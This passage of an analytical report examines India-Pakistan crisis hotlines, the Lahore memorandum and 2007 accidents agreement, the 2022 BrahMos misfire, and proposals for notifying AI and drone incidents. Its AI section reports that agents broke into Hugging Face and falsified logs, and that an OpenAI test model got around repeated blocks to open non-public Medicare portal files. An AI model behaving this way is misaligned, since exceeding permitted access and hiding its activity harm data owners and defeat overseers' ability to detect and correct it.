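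By Chauhan's timings, Pakistan waited between five and a half and six and a half hours. India's foreign ministry gave a more mundane explanation at the time, saying that Pakistan had had technical trouble connecting to the hotline, had requested the call through its high commission around midday, and had then waited until Ghai was free. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army that wants more time can say that its officer is "not available".

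Chauhan has reasons to stress India's control over events. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* objects that he largely repeated the government's version and passed over the Indian fighter jets lost on the first night. He is more credible on India's delay, which he was in a position to know about, than on Pakistan's motives, which he was guessing at as an opponent. He thinks Pakistan called because it believed it had done enough damage to India and was losing the ability to fly from its air bases.

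### Whether Washington mediated

Pakistan denies that it asked for the ceasefire. Its spokesman said that on 10 May, after retaliating, Pakistan responded to India's earlier request at the urging of foreign governments. This account is consistent with President Trump's repeated claim that he mediated, which India rejects.

The call at 3.35 p.m. does not disprove the American claim. Washington could have pressed Pakistan to call or India to answer, and the two officers would still have settled the terms without an American on the line. Chauhan rejects Trump's version and has suggested that Pakistan leaked the details to the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026). If he is right about the leak, American officials were in touch with at least one side that day, which makes some American role more plausible.

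Each of the three governments benefits from its own version. Trump wants credit for peace, Pakistan gains from American involvement, and India has long insisted on dealing with Pakistan directly. The public evidence suggests that the Indian and Pakistani militaries reached the agreement directly, under some outside pressure, but does not show how much that pressure mattered.

### A civilian back-channel

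In May 2026, a year after the fighting, the Indian Express reported growing support among officials in Delhi for adding a confidential civilian channel. It also reported that Doval's office knew Pakistan was willing. India's political leaders had not yet decided. The article relies on unnamed sources, so it is better evidence of a debate inside the government than of a coming change in policy.

The main reason was the danger of another attack. India now says it will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war, and it describes its 2025 operation as only paused. The next crisis could therefore move quickly from an attack to military strikes, and the sources said the two countries had no established way of managing it. A DGMO can arrange a ceasefire once his government wants one, but he cannot negotiate over what India expects Pakistan to do about militants.

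The other reasons concerned the United States. Pakistan had become an intermediary in American talks with Iran, and its army chief, Munir, had Trump's support. Indian officials feared this would make it harder to rally foreign pressure on Pakistan after an attack. They also hoped direct contact would "firewall" India against intervention by Trump.

India's government says that terror and talks cannot go together, but the officials thought the channel was consistent with this policy because they regarded it as a way to manage crises. Civilians would lead it on the Indian side, though the Pakistani representatives might be soldiers. Pakistan's national security adviser since April 2025 has been Lieutenant General Asim Malik, who also heads the country's main intelligence agency. He would be closer than a civilian adviser to Munir, the army chief, and so better placed to make promises that the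 army would keep.

### Faster weapons and a slow telephone

The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations (DGMOs) used their hotline to end the fighting of May 2025, but its speed depended on how quickly the two officers and their governments could act. The firing was due to stop 85 minutes after the call began, many times longer than a ballistic missile needs to fly between the two capitals. An event as short as a missile flight could be over before one DGMO reached the other to explain it.

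Better hotline equipment would solve only part of this problem. Sethi argues that secure equipment and clear procedures are easier to provide than the political will to use them. On 10 May, by Chauhan's account, India waited because it wanted to strike more targets. DNA's *What happened when Pakistan called India, pleading to stop attacks* quotes him as saying, "War is about taking decisions faster." An army that follows this principle has a reason to finish its attacks before it picks up the phone, and faster weapons let it do more damage while the other side waits.

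The waiting side may then conclude that its opponent does not intend to stop. That is especially dangerous between nuclear powers. Each further strike on Pakistan's air bases, for example, could make its leaders worry more about what they would have left to fight with.

India and Pakistan could shorten the exchanges that do not require a political decision. CSIS's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in South Asia* (2004) sets out a proposal by a group of senior Indians, Pakistanis and Americans for a centre in each capital that would operate around the clock and send written messages in agreed formats. Staff could send less sensitive messages on their own authority, while senior officials would still approve anything about a major incident. A dedicated cable would have cost only $10,000 to $50,000 a year.

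Singh also prefers written messages between hostile governments, because a careless remark on the telephone can make a crisis worse. Writing normally takes longer, but officials could prepare most of the wording in advance. A form stating that a drone had lost contact, with blanks for its position and course, would be quicker to send than an improvised explanation.

India and Pakistan could also agree that a DGMO or his deputy must answer a call within a few minutes, since answering does not commit an army to a ceasefire. If Ghai had spoken to Abdullah that morning, India could still have refused to stop, but it would have heard directly what Pakistan was offering and what Pakistan might do if the strikes continued.

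## The Lahore memorandum, the 2007 accidents agreement and the 2022 missile misfire

A hotline allows officers to report an accident but does not oblige them to. In a 1999 memorandum, India and Pakistan accepted a duty to report certain dangerous incidents, and they put part of that duty into a formal agreement in 2007. The closest thing to a test of it came in March 2022, when an Indian missile accidentally flew into Pakistan and India took two days to admit it.

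### Eight undertakings at Lahore

Nine months after both countries tested nuclear weapons, their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore. On 21 February 1999, the two foreign secretaries signed a memorandum in the prime ministers' presence. The text, in PA-X's *Memorandum of Understanding*, has eight numbered clauses. The table shows the status of each clause as of October 2026.

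| Clause | Undertaking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consult on security concepts and nuclear doctrines | Lapsed: last known nuclear talks in December 2012 |
| 2 | Give notice of ballistic missile tests and conclude an agreement on it | Became the 2005 agreement |
| 3 | Guard against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, and report dangerous incidents | Partly became the 2007 agreement |
| 4 | Keep up each side's own moratorium on nuclear tests | Observed without an agreement |
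| 5 | Conclude an agreement on preventing incidents at sea | No agreement known |
| 6 | Review existing CBMs and, "where necessary", set up bodies to monitor them | No standing body; reviews lapsed with the talks |
| 7 | Review and improve communication links | Partly carried out: foreign secretaries' hotline agreed in 2004 |
| 8 | Consult on disarmament issues under negotiation in multilateral forums | No current consultations known |

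The moratorium on nuclear tests has held since 1998, even though clause 4 lets either country resume testing without the other's consent if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The moratorium has probably held because a test would be very hard to hide and would anger foreign governments, which gives each side its own reasons not to test. Clause 5 has been less successful. When Indian and Pakistani warships collided in September 2026, India had to base its protest on the 1991 agreement on military exercises.

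The memorandum has no ratification clause, no set duration and no procedure for withdrawal. It left the technical details to experts, who were to meet before mid-1999 "with a view to reaching bilateral agreements". It is best understood as a political promise, in large part to negotiate. The duty to report incidents in clause 3 is more definite, because the two sides "undertake to notify" each other immediately, and this does not depend on a later treaty.

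### Kargil and the delay

Within three months of the signing, India and Pakistan were at war in Kargil, and the fighting lasted through the middle of 1999. Mehmood and Spencer-Churchill write in *Impact of Global Arms Control Crisis on Arms Restraint in South Asia* (2026) that the conflict "effectively buried" what the two leaders had begun at Lahore.

That claim is too strong. The Stimson Center describes a stalemate, prolonged by the military standoff of 2001–02, and then a new dialogue from 2004 that produced three nuclear measures in three years. Two of them, the agreements on missile tests and accidents, carried out promises made at Lahore. Mehmood and Spencer-Churchill also state that the two countries never pursued their promise to notify each other of missile tests, which overlooks the 2005 agreement to do so.

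The Kargil conflict delayed these promises by several years but did not end them. Most of the clauses that have since lapsed required officials to keep meeting, and they lasted for more than a decade after the conflict.

### Pakistan's proposals for wider restraint

Pakistan had wanted much more than the memorandum gave it. In October 1998 it proposed a Strategic Restraint Regime. Mehmood and Spencer-Churchill list its three linked parts as restraint in nuclear weapons and missiles, a balance of conventional forces, and the settlement of disputes. The link between the first two matters most to Pakistan, which would be reluctant to limit its nuclear weapons unless India also limited its larger army. The Lahore memorandum included some modest nuclear measures but did not address the size of either country's conventional forces.

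Pakistan has returned to the idea several times. Dawn (2025) mentions further proposals in 2012. It also reports that General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior officer, called for "reciprocal measures for nuclear risk reduction" in a speech on 22 April 2025, the day of the Pahalgam attack.

Mehmood and Spencer-Churchill give the fullest account of why India declined, but it calls for some caution because they published it in a Pakistani journal and blame India for most of the region's instability. They report that India says its nuclear weapons are meant to deter China, so any limits would have to include China too. They add that India does not accept Pakistan as its nuclear equal and cites terrorism as its reason for suspending dialogue.

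The argument about China is serious. Mehmood and Spencer-Churchill themselves put the range of India's Agni-V missile at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, far more than India needs to reach any part of Pakistan. India could hardly agree with Pakistan to limit such missiles while China remained free to build more. The same applies to conventional forces, since India can move divisions and aircraft from one border to the other. The argument is less convincing for India's short-range missiles, which are most useful against Pakistan, and the two countries could in principle limit those alone.

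Kargil gave India another reason for doubt, because Pakistan had proposed a regime of restraint in October 1998 and its soldiers were holding Indian positions by May 1999. Mehmood and Spencer-Churchill say only that the conflict "broke out" and do not consider how it affected Indian trust.

India signed two nuclear confidence-building agreements with Pakistan after Lahore and later agreed to extend one of them twice, so it is wrong to say that India has consistently refused such measures. It has accepted those that leave its forces as they are and refused those that would shrink or restrict them.

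### The missing review body

Clause 6 of the memorandum could have led to a permanent commission to oversee all the agreements. But it required one only "where necessary", so either government could say it saw no need. India had already resisted a clause on regular contacts in the 1988 agreement.

For some years, the officials who met for talks on nuclear CBMs helped maintain the agreements. At their sixth round, in December 2011, they recommended to their foreign secretaries that the two countries extend the 2007 agreement on accidents, according to Dawn. After the talks stopped, nobody had the regular job of checking whether an agreement was about to expire or asking whether the other side had kept it.

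Mehmood proposes a Bilateral Consultative Commission to handle questions about how the 1988 agreement is interpreted, implemented and applied. A commission with a wider remit could also have helped after the 2022 misfire, when India and Pakistan disagreed about where the missile came from and what path it took. Officers from the two air forces could have compared their records in private. Pakistan instead demanded a joint investigation, which India had reason to refuse because it would have let Pakistani officers see India's missile procedures.

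A commission created on paper might never meet. The 2005 agreement on missile tests requires annual consultations, and those have lapsed. The commission would probably need a fixed date and a narrow agenda, as the exchange of nuclear lists has, so that a meeting did not look like the start of wider talks.

### What the 2007 agreement requires

The two governments first discussed a draft agreement on nuclear accidents in April 2006, as the Mail & Guardian's *Pakistan, India reduce risk of ‘accidental’ nuclear war* (2006) reported. They signed it in New Delhi on 21 February 2007, exactly eight years after the Lahore memorandum. According to Mishra and Ahmed (2014), in *Cooperative measures to support the Indo-Pak Agreement Reducing Risk from Accidents*, the agreement arose from the fear that one side might mistake the other's accidental nuclear detonation for a deliberate attack.

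Article 2 of the text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes, requires each side to notify the other "immediately" of an accident relating to nuclear weapons under its jurisdiction or control. This applies to accidents that could create a risk of radioactive fallout harmful to both sides or of nuclear war between them. The state where the accident happens must also act at once to limit the radiation.

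If a fire at an Indian depot near the border damaged a warhead and the smoke could carry plutonium into Pakistan, India would have to report it. India would not have to report an accident in which a lorry carrying a warhead overturned in southern India and nothing leaked.

A harder case, between these two, is an explosion at a missile base near the border that releases no radiation but looks to Pakistan like the start of a war. The last sentence of Article 2 requires a report only for accidents that may cause a significant release across the border "or have security implication for the other Party". A government could read the quoted words as describing the release, so that an accident without a release would need no report. The wider reading, in which they describe the accident itself, is better because the narrow one would make the separate reference to nuclear war almost pointless. But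 a government that wanted to keep quiet could still use the narrow reading.

The agreement does not define "immediately" in hours or minutes. It also has no standard form like the one for missile tests, so officials would have to write the message during the emergency. Under Article 4, they should use the foreign secretaries' hotline, the DGMO hotline or another agreed link, and may also go through diplomats if the urgency allows. The article also allows requests for urgent information, so a government that sees something alarming can ask about it without waiting to be notified.

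The 2007 duty is narrower than the one in the Lahore memorandum, which covers "any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident" that could create the same dangers. The 2007 text covers only accidents relating to nuclear weapons. If a commander launched a missile without orders, the memorandum would clearly apply, but India or Pakistan could argue that a deliberate act was not an accident under the 2007 agreement. The 2007 text also drops the word "unexplained", which was valuable because it required a report before anyone had found the cause.

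The Stimson Center regrets that the agreement also leaves out accidents in civilian nuclear programmes, which could spread contamination across the border just as a damaged weapon could. It describes the agreement as untested because neither country has had a nuclear weapons accident, though it would be more accurate to say that neither has made one public. Article 5 restricts what each side may tell others, so outsiders might never learn that one country had reported an accident to the other. They would be even less likely to learn of an accident that a government had failed to report.

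### Whether the agreement is still in force

India and Pakistan must both consent to each five-year extension of the agreement, and in 2017 they did so without meeting. Dawn reported that Pakistan proposed the extension a few weeks before the term ended and India accepted in a diplomatic note. That term ran to 20 February 2017, according to the High Commission of India, Islamabad, so the next would have ended on about 20 February 2022, seventeen days before the missile misfire.

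Neither government is known to have announced a further extension. This is some evidence that the agreement was not renewed, because Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publicised the previous extension on the day it took effect and presented it as a sign of Pakistan's commitment to stability. It would have had the same reason to publicise another in 2022. But the two governments could have repeated the 2017 exchange of notes without announcing it.

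On the public evidence, the 2007 agreement has probably lapsed, but only the two foreign ministries can say for certain. If they renewed it in 2022, they will have to decide by February 2027 whether to renew it again. Otherwise, the broader but less binding promise in the Lahore memorandum remains, since it has no expiry date.

### Seven minutes on 9 March 2022

Pakistan's air force detected a fast-moving object near Sirsa, 104 kilometres inside India, at 6.43 p.m. Pakistani time on 9 March 2022. The object was flying south-west at 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound. After 70 or 80 kilometres it turned north-west, and it crossed the border three minutes after Pakistan detected it. It flew another 124 kilometres and crashed near the town of Mian Channu less than seven minutes after detection, damaging civilian property but hurting nobody. These details come from Pakistani military briefings,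 which the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) compares with other evidence.

The missile was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It carried no warhead. American intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, though Indian media often describe it as nuclear-capable. The missile apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so the crew could not stop it after launch. India had issued no warning to pilots, and several airliners were close to the missile's path.

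Indian officials later said the missile was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected it. The Federation of American Scientists thinks they are probably right, because India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. At the speed Pakistan recorded, the missile would have needed three or four minutes to cover that distance. If the officials are right, Pakistan's account of its "perfect" response leaves out a substantial part of the flight.

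Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down, and its officers explained that peacetime procedures differ from those in a crisis. It reportedly stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert. In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary notes that some media accounts suggested Pakistan also considered retaliation until it had examined the crash site.

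Several signs pointed to an accident. Frank O'Donnell, an analyst of South Asian nuclear policy, notes in South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* that India had fired one missile, not dozens, and that Pakistan saw no troop movements and intercepted no unusual communications. Those signs would have been missing or ambiguous during a crisis, when Indian forces would have been moving anyway. According to Scientific American, Pakistan's military might have taken the missile for an attack and responded if it had been fired during a period of tension.

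### India's admission and its inquiry

Pakistan's military described the flight to journalists on 10 March. India's defence ministry made its first public statement on 11 March, two days after the launch. The ministry blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced a high-level inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

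Pakistani officials said India did not use the military hotline, and the foreign secretaries' line also went unused. The governments' full correspondence is not public, but Clary infers from Pakistani statements that India acknowledged the missile only after Pakistan had told the press about it. Pakistan does not seem to have used a hotline to ask what had happened, though it had good reason to.

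India's admission did not satisfy Pakistan, which summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad and told him that "simplistic explanations" would not do, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022). Pakistan's bases reportedly stayed on alert until the afternoon of 14 March, three days after India's statement. If that is correct, the late public apology did little to reassure Pakistan's military.

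India's explanation also changed. On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that a missile had been "accidentally released" during maintenance and inspection, and that India "later learnt" it had landed in Pakistan (Rediff, 2022). He did not say how much later. The Wire noted that he no longer mentioned a technical malfunction. He insisted that the missile system was very reliable, and Indian officials soon began to cite human error.

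According to CASS, a Pakistani think tank, the inquiry found that officers had not followed standard procedures. The Indian Air Force dismissed three of them. Carelessness by the crew is a plausible cause, but India also had a financial reason to prefer that explanation to a technical fault. Six weeks before the accident, it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for $375 million, its largest defence export contract. Pakistan rejected the findings, arguing that India was blaming individuals to hide "systemic loopholes", and repeated its demand for a joint investigation.

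### Whether India had a duty to tell Pakistan

The 2007 agreement did not require notice of the misfire, even if it was still in force. The misfire might have led to war, but the agreement covers that danger only when it arises from an accident "relating to nuclear weapons", and this accident involved an unarmed conventional missile. The 2005 agreement did not apply either, because it concerns planned tests of ballistic missiles.

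Pakistan has a better argument under the Lahore memorandum. Clause 3 covers any accidental incident that could create a risk of nuclear war, and its reporting duty does not mention the type of weapon. The Indian government later told a High Court that the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. India could reply that the clause begins with nuclear weapons and concerns only them, that the risk of nuclear war was remote when there was no crisis, and that the memorandum is not a treaty. India's silence probably went against the purpose of clause 3, but is hard to call a breach of law.

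Clary and CASS both rely on the 1991 airspace agreement, which requires each side to report accidental violations to the other's air force "without delay". This is the strongest legal case against India, though not a certain one. As with drones, the wording is broad enough to cover a missile, but India could argue that a missile is not an aircraft. The duty is also to report the results of an investigation, so India might argue that it could not report until its inquiry had finished. That would satisfy the wording but leave Pakistan's air force without an explanation in the meantime.

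So the two countries had agreements on nuclear accidents, missile tests and stray aircraft, and none of them plainly covered a stray conventional missile.

### Why India may have stayed silent

India may not have known at first where the missile had gone. Rajnath Singh's words "later learnt" suggest this, and Clary thinks officials may have assumed the missile had come down in India. He also suggests they may have hoped Pakistan would not notice it or find the wreckage, which could reveal secrets about its technology.

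Ignorance can explain only part of the delay. The crew knew within seconds that a missile had left its launcher without orders. Indian defence sources said it had followed the route it would have taken in a war. If so, officers at the base had reason to fear that it was heading for Pakistan. After Pakistan's briefing on 10 March, India could have had little doubt, yet it waited until the next day to speak.

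Embarrassment is a more likely reason for that last delay. An admission would damage the reputation of a missile India was trying to export, end some officers' careers and give Pakistan grounds for complaint. Officials may also have wanted to establish the cause before saying anything, which is normal but unwise when a neighbour's aircraft are on alert.

A duty to report would work better if states did not have to explain an accident before reporting it. Within minutes, India could have sent a message saying that a missile had launched without authorisation, that it was unarmed, and that the cause and landing place were unknown. The message might not have arrived before the crash, but it would have reached Pakistani commanders during the hours they spent deciding how to interpret the launch. They would have had to consider whether the message was a trick, but it would have been more credible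 when no second missile followed.

*Accidental/Inadvertent Indian Missile Launch and Procedural Arms Control in South Asia* recommends that India and Pakistan notify each other of incidents, alert each other before training, agree on common principles for training standards, set zones that missiles may not enter and ban tests in areas where forces are deployed for operations. Clary suggests that both countries aim their missiles by default at empty land such as the Thar desert, much as the United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to aim theirs at the open ocean. This would not have prevented the 2022 launch, but it could have kept the missile out of Pakistan, and either country could do it without the other's cooperation.

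The Stimson Center argues that advance notice of cruise missile tests would have left Pakistan better prepared. This is doubtful, because India fired the missile by accident in 2022 and would have had no test to announce. The misfire had led to no new agreement by the time of a later Stimson Center assessment.

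## Notification of AI incidents

When India's missile went astray in 2022, the crew knew at once that it had launched. A government may know much less about an AI incident, because the software may give no sign of a fault or a company in another country may be running it. A duty to report AI incidents therefore has to allow for governments that don't know about an incident, as well as those that are embarrassed to report one.

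### Drones, software agents and forged messages

The crew of a military system can misidentify a target, as the USS *Vincennes* crew did in 1988 when they mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter. An uncrewed system can also cross a border, as Indian officials alleged a Pakistani drone did in the Poonch sector of Indian-held Kashmir on 9 June 2026. Pakistan rejected the accusation as a pretext for military pressure, according to the CounterPunch opinion article *How Drones and Information Warfare Are Reshaping India-Pakistan Crises* (2026). The Pakistani newspaper Daily Times described similar Indian reports of drones that flew high over the Poonch and Mendhar sectors and turned back within five minutes, but added that many analysts dismissed the reports as propaganda.

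The two governments do not agree that the drones were there, and neither account shows whether a pilot or a computer was steering them. If a flight lasts only five minutes, a report will usually arrive too late to affect it, though it could still influence what the other army does next.

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for example by searching websites and running commands. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That case involved two American companies. A better example of what one state might have to tell another came a month earlier, when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal.

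Synthetic media, meaning images, sound or video generated by software, can be used to fake an order or an attack. AI-generated deepfakes spread during the fighting of May 2025, as did a forged memo in which Pakistan appeared to admit a radiation leak. Forging a memo doesn't require AI, but AI makes a convincing voice or video much cheaper to produce. In 2008 a hoax caller reached Pakistan's leadership by posing as an Indian leader, a deception that would be easier today.

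The state whose leader or letterhead was copied has to warn the other side, because the forger will not. After the memo appeared, for example, Pakistan could have told India directly that it had issued no such document. India might still have had doubts, because a government hiding a real leak would say the same.

### How Australia learned of a breach

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicine. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It got around repeated blocks and opened both public and non-public files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI said the files included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the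 model had accessed patient records.

The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
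| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice a breach by its own agent. It found the breach only while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It then waited at least 29 more days before telling Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

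Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The 2022 misfire supports the same conclusion.

Australia's government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. The agency then rated the breach as "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. A report between nuclear rivals would need a named recipient who was on duty and had orders to pass it on.

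Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia therefore depended on the company to report it. If the United States had been obliged to notify Australia of such incidents, it could not have done so until OpenAI told American officials.

This problem would be more dangerous between India and Pakistan. If an American company were testing an AI agent in an Indian data centre and the agent entered a Pakistani ministry's network, India would not know until the company told it. Meanwhile, Pakistan's investigators might trace the traffic to India and suspect Indian intelligence. India could honestly deny involvement, but Pakistan could not tell from the denial alone whether it was true.

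India and Pakistan could reduce this danger by requiring companies that run AI systems on their territory to quickly report serious incidents to the government. Australia is considering a mandatory scheme, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. But neither country could easily enforce such a law against a company that ran its agents entirely from the United States, so in those cases they would depend on the company or the US government.

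### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. It also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed both a day later but wrote "AI" throughout, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council wrote "in November 2026".

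The United States and China had not held an official dialogue on AI since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the new dialogue had already held its first session by the time of the announcement. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as the first, but the White House's reference to a "next" exchange supports the Chinese account.

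The White House did not give a start date for the US-China channel for AI incidents, define which incidents would justify using it or specify what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent described it as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, who would staff it and what would follow an alert were still not public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

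The threshold for notification matters most, and experts interviewed by VOA suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shut down a hospital. The Australian breach would count under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. Triolo's test could produce a very large number of reports, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Chan's would keep the number manageable, but a government might blame its rival for a minor intrusion before learning what had happened.

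Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The Australian case supports him. Without such rules, an American official could have a direct line to Beijing but not know of any incidents to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026). The Chinese account that Rediff quotes says only that AI should remain under human control. It is unconfirmed whether officials also held the separate dialogue session due that month.

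Placing the dialogue within the trade talks gives officials a regular reason to meet, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents still discussed AI safety, which is mildly encouraging. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

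### A minimum duty for India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan could adopt a narrower and more precise text than the American and Chinese announcement. The example below is hypothetical, and its time limits are illustrative.

1. Each state shall notify the other when it learns that any of the following has happened or may have happened without its government's orders: an uncrewed vehicle or weapon under its control has crossed the border or the Line of Control, or has fired across it; or a software agent operating from its territory has entered a government, military or essential-service network in the other state. It shall also give notice of any counterfeit message in the name of its leaders or armed forces that could make the other state expect an attack.
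2. It shall send the first notice within 15 minutes for a vehicle or weapon, one hour for a counterfeit message and 24 hours for a network. A fuller account shall follow within 72 hours.
3. The first notice shall state what happened, when and where, whether any vehicle involved is armed, and whether the sender still controls the system. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer. Neither state need disclose software or explain the cause.
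4. Notices shall go in writing between duty officers at the two military headquarters, who shall acknowledge them at once, day or night. The DGMO hotline shall serve as the reserve.
5. A notice is not an admission of fault. It does not excuse a deliberate act or limit the other state's right to defend itself.

Clause 1 covers every uncrewed vehicle, whether or not AI caused the problem. An officer who has lost contact with a drone will rarely know whether the cause was software, weather or enemy jamming, and a duty limited to AI errors would let him wait until he found out. The words "may have happened" are also meant to prevent this delay. Clause 1 avoids the word "accident", which left room for argument in the 2007 agreement. It applies whether or not a weapon is nuclear.

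For networks, clause 1 combines parts of the two American suggestions. Unauthorised entry is enough to require notification, as Triolo proposed, but only if the network belongs to the government, the armed forces or an essential service such as a hospital. India would have to report an AI agent that got into a Pakistani ministry's files, but not one that got into a shopping website. The 24-hour limit runs from when the government learns of the entry, so domestic law would need to set a separate deadline for companies to report to the government.

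Clause 4 resembles the "drone incident prevention mechanism" that Sahar Khan proposes in a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. The two countries would use this dedicated channel for rapid clarification when a drone crossed the border. The mechanism would include procedures for identifying whose drone it was and techniques for calming the situation. Khan argues that traditional hotlines rely on the assumption that people have time to establish who was responsible, whereas future incidents may involve swarms or false radar tracks.

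She is right that the present hotline is poorly suited to reporting AI incidents. It connects the offices of two senior officers, and on 10 May 2025, by Chauhan's account, India kept Pakistan waiting on it for hours. Junior officers on duty around the clock could acknowledge a message about a drone without committing their governments to anything.

But a new line could go unused, as existing ones apparently did during the 2022 misfire. A daily test message would help keep a drone channel working and make using it routine. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar point about the line between the United States and China.

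### A drone across the Line of Control

Suppose an unarmed Indian surveillance drone is patrolling near Poonch at 90 kilometres an hour. At 2 a.m., it loses its radio link 3 kilometres from the Line of Control. Its software is supposed to bring it home, but jamming has corrupted its satellite positioning, so it flies west and crosses the line at 2.02 a.m.

The operators are not alarmed at first, because drones often lose contact for a minute or two. By 2.05 the drone has failed to turn back, and the Indian duty officer realises that it may have crossed. Under clause 2, he has until 2.20 to send a notice. He fills in a prepared form and sends it at 2.11:

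- **Object:** one uncrewed aircraft, unarmed
- **Last contact:** 2 a.m., with coordinates
- **Course and speed:** west, 90 kilometres an hour
- **Control:** none
- **Remaining flight time:** about two hours
- **Cause:** unknown

By then the drone is 13.5 kilometres beyond the line. If he had used the full 15 minutes, it would have been 27 kilometres past it. Even a prompt notice may therefore reach Pakistan after its radar has picked up the drone, and an automated air-defence system could already have fired.

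Pakistan's duty officer acknowledges the notice and compares it with the radar picture. If he sees one slow object on the stated course, the notice is probably true. Pakistan can track the drone or shoot it down, and clause 5 preserves its right to defend itself. India loses little if Pakistan fires, since India has already lost control of the drone. But if the radar shows four objects, or one that turns towards an air base, the radar picture does not match the notice and Pakistan should treat it as a possible attack.

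Pakistan can later check the notice against the wreckage. If it finds explosives in a drone that India called unarmed, it can show that the notice was false. India has to accept that Pakistani engineers may examine the drone, but they would probably do so whether or not India reported it, so giving notice does India little harm beyond some embarrassment.

India sends its fuller account within 72 hours. It might confirm that the drone was on a surveillance flight, lost contact and failed to return, and say whether similar drones are still flying. India does not have to mention the corrupted satellite signal.

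India's main reason to comply is that Pakistan might otherwise strike the post that launched the drone. The duty to notify would also make silence more suspicious, because Pakistan could reasonably infer that an unreported Indian drone had crossed on purpose. That inference is useful when it is correct, but it would be dangerous if Indian operators had failed to notice the crossing.

The procedure works best when the two sides are not fighting. In a conflict like that of May 2025, with many drones in the air, a Pakistani officer might be unable to tell which radar track a notice referred to, and would have more reason to suspect a trick.

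### Slow attribution, false excuses and exposed weaknesses

A 15-minute limit may be workable even though investigators can take weeks to establish who was behind an incident, because the sender does not have to identify an unknown attacker. An army normally knows when one of its own drones is missing, and it can report that before anyone has examined the wreckage.

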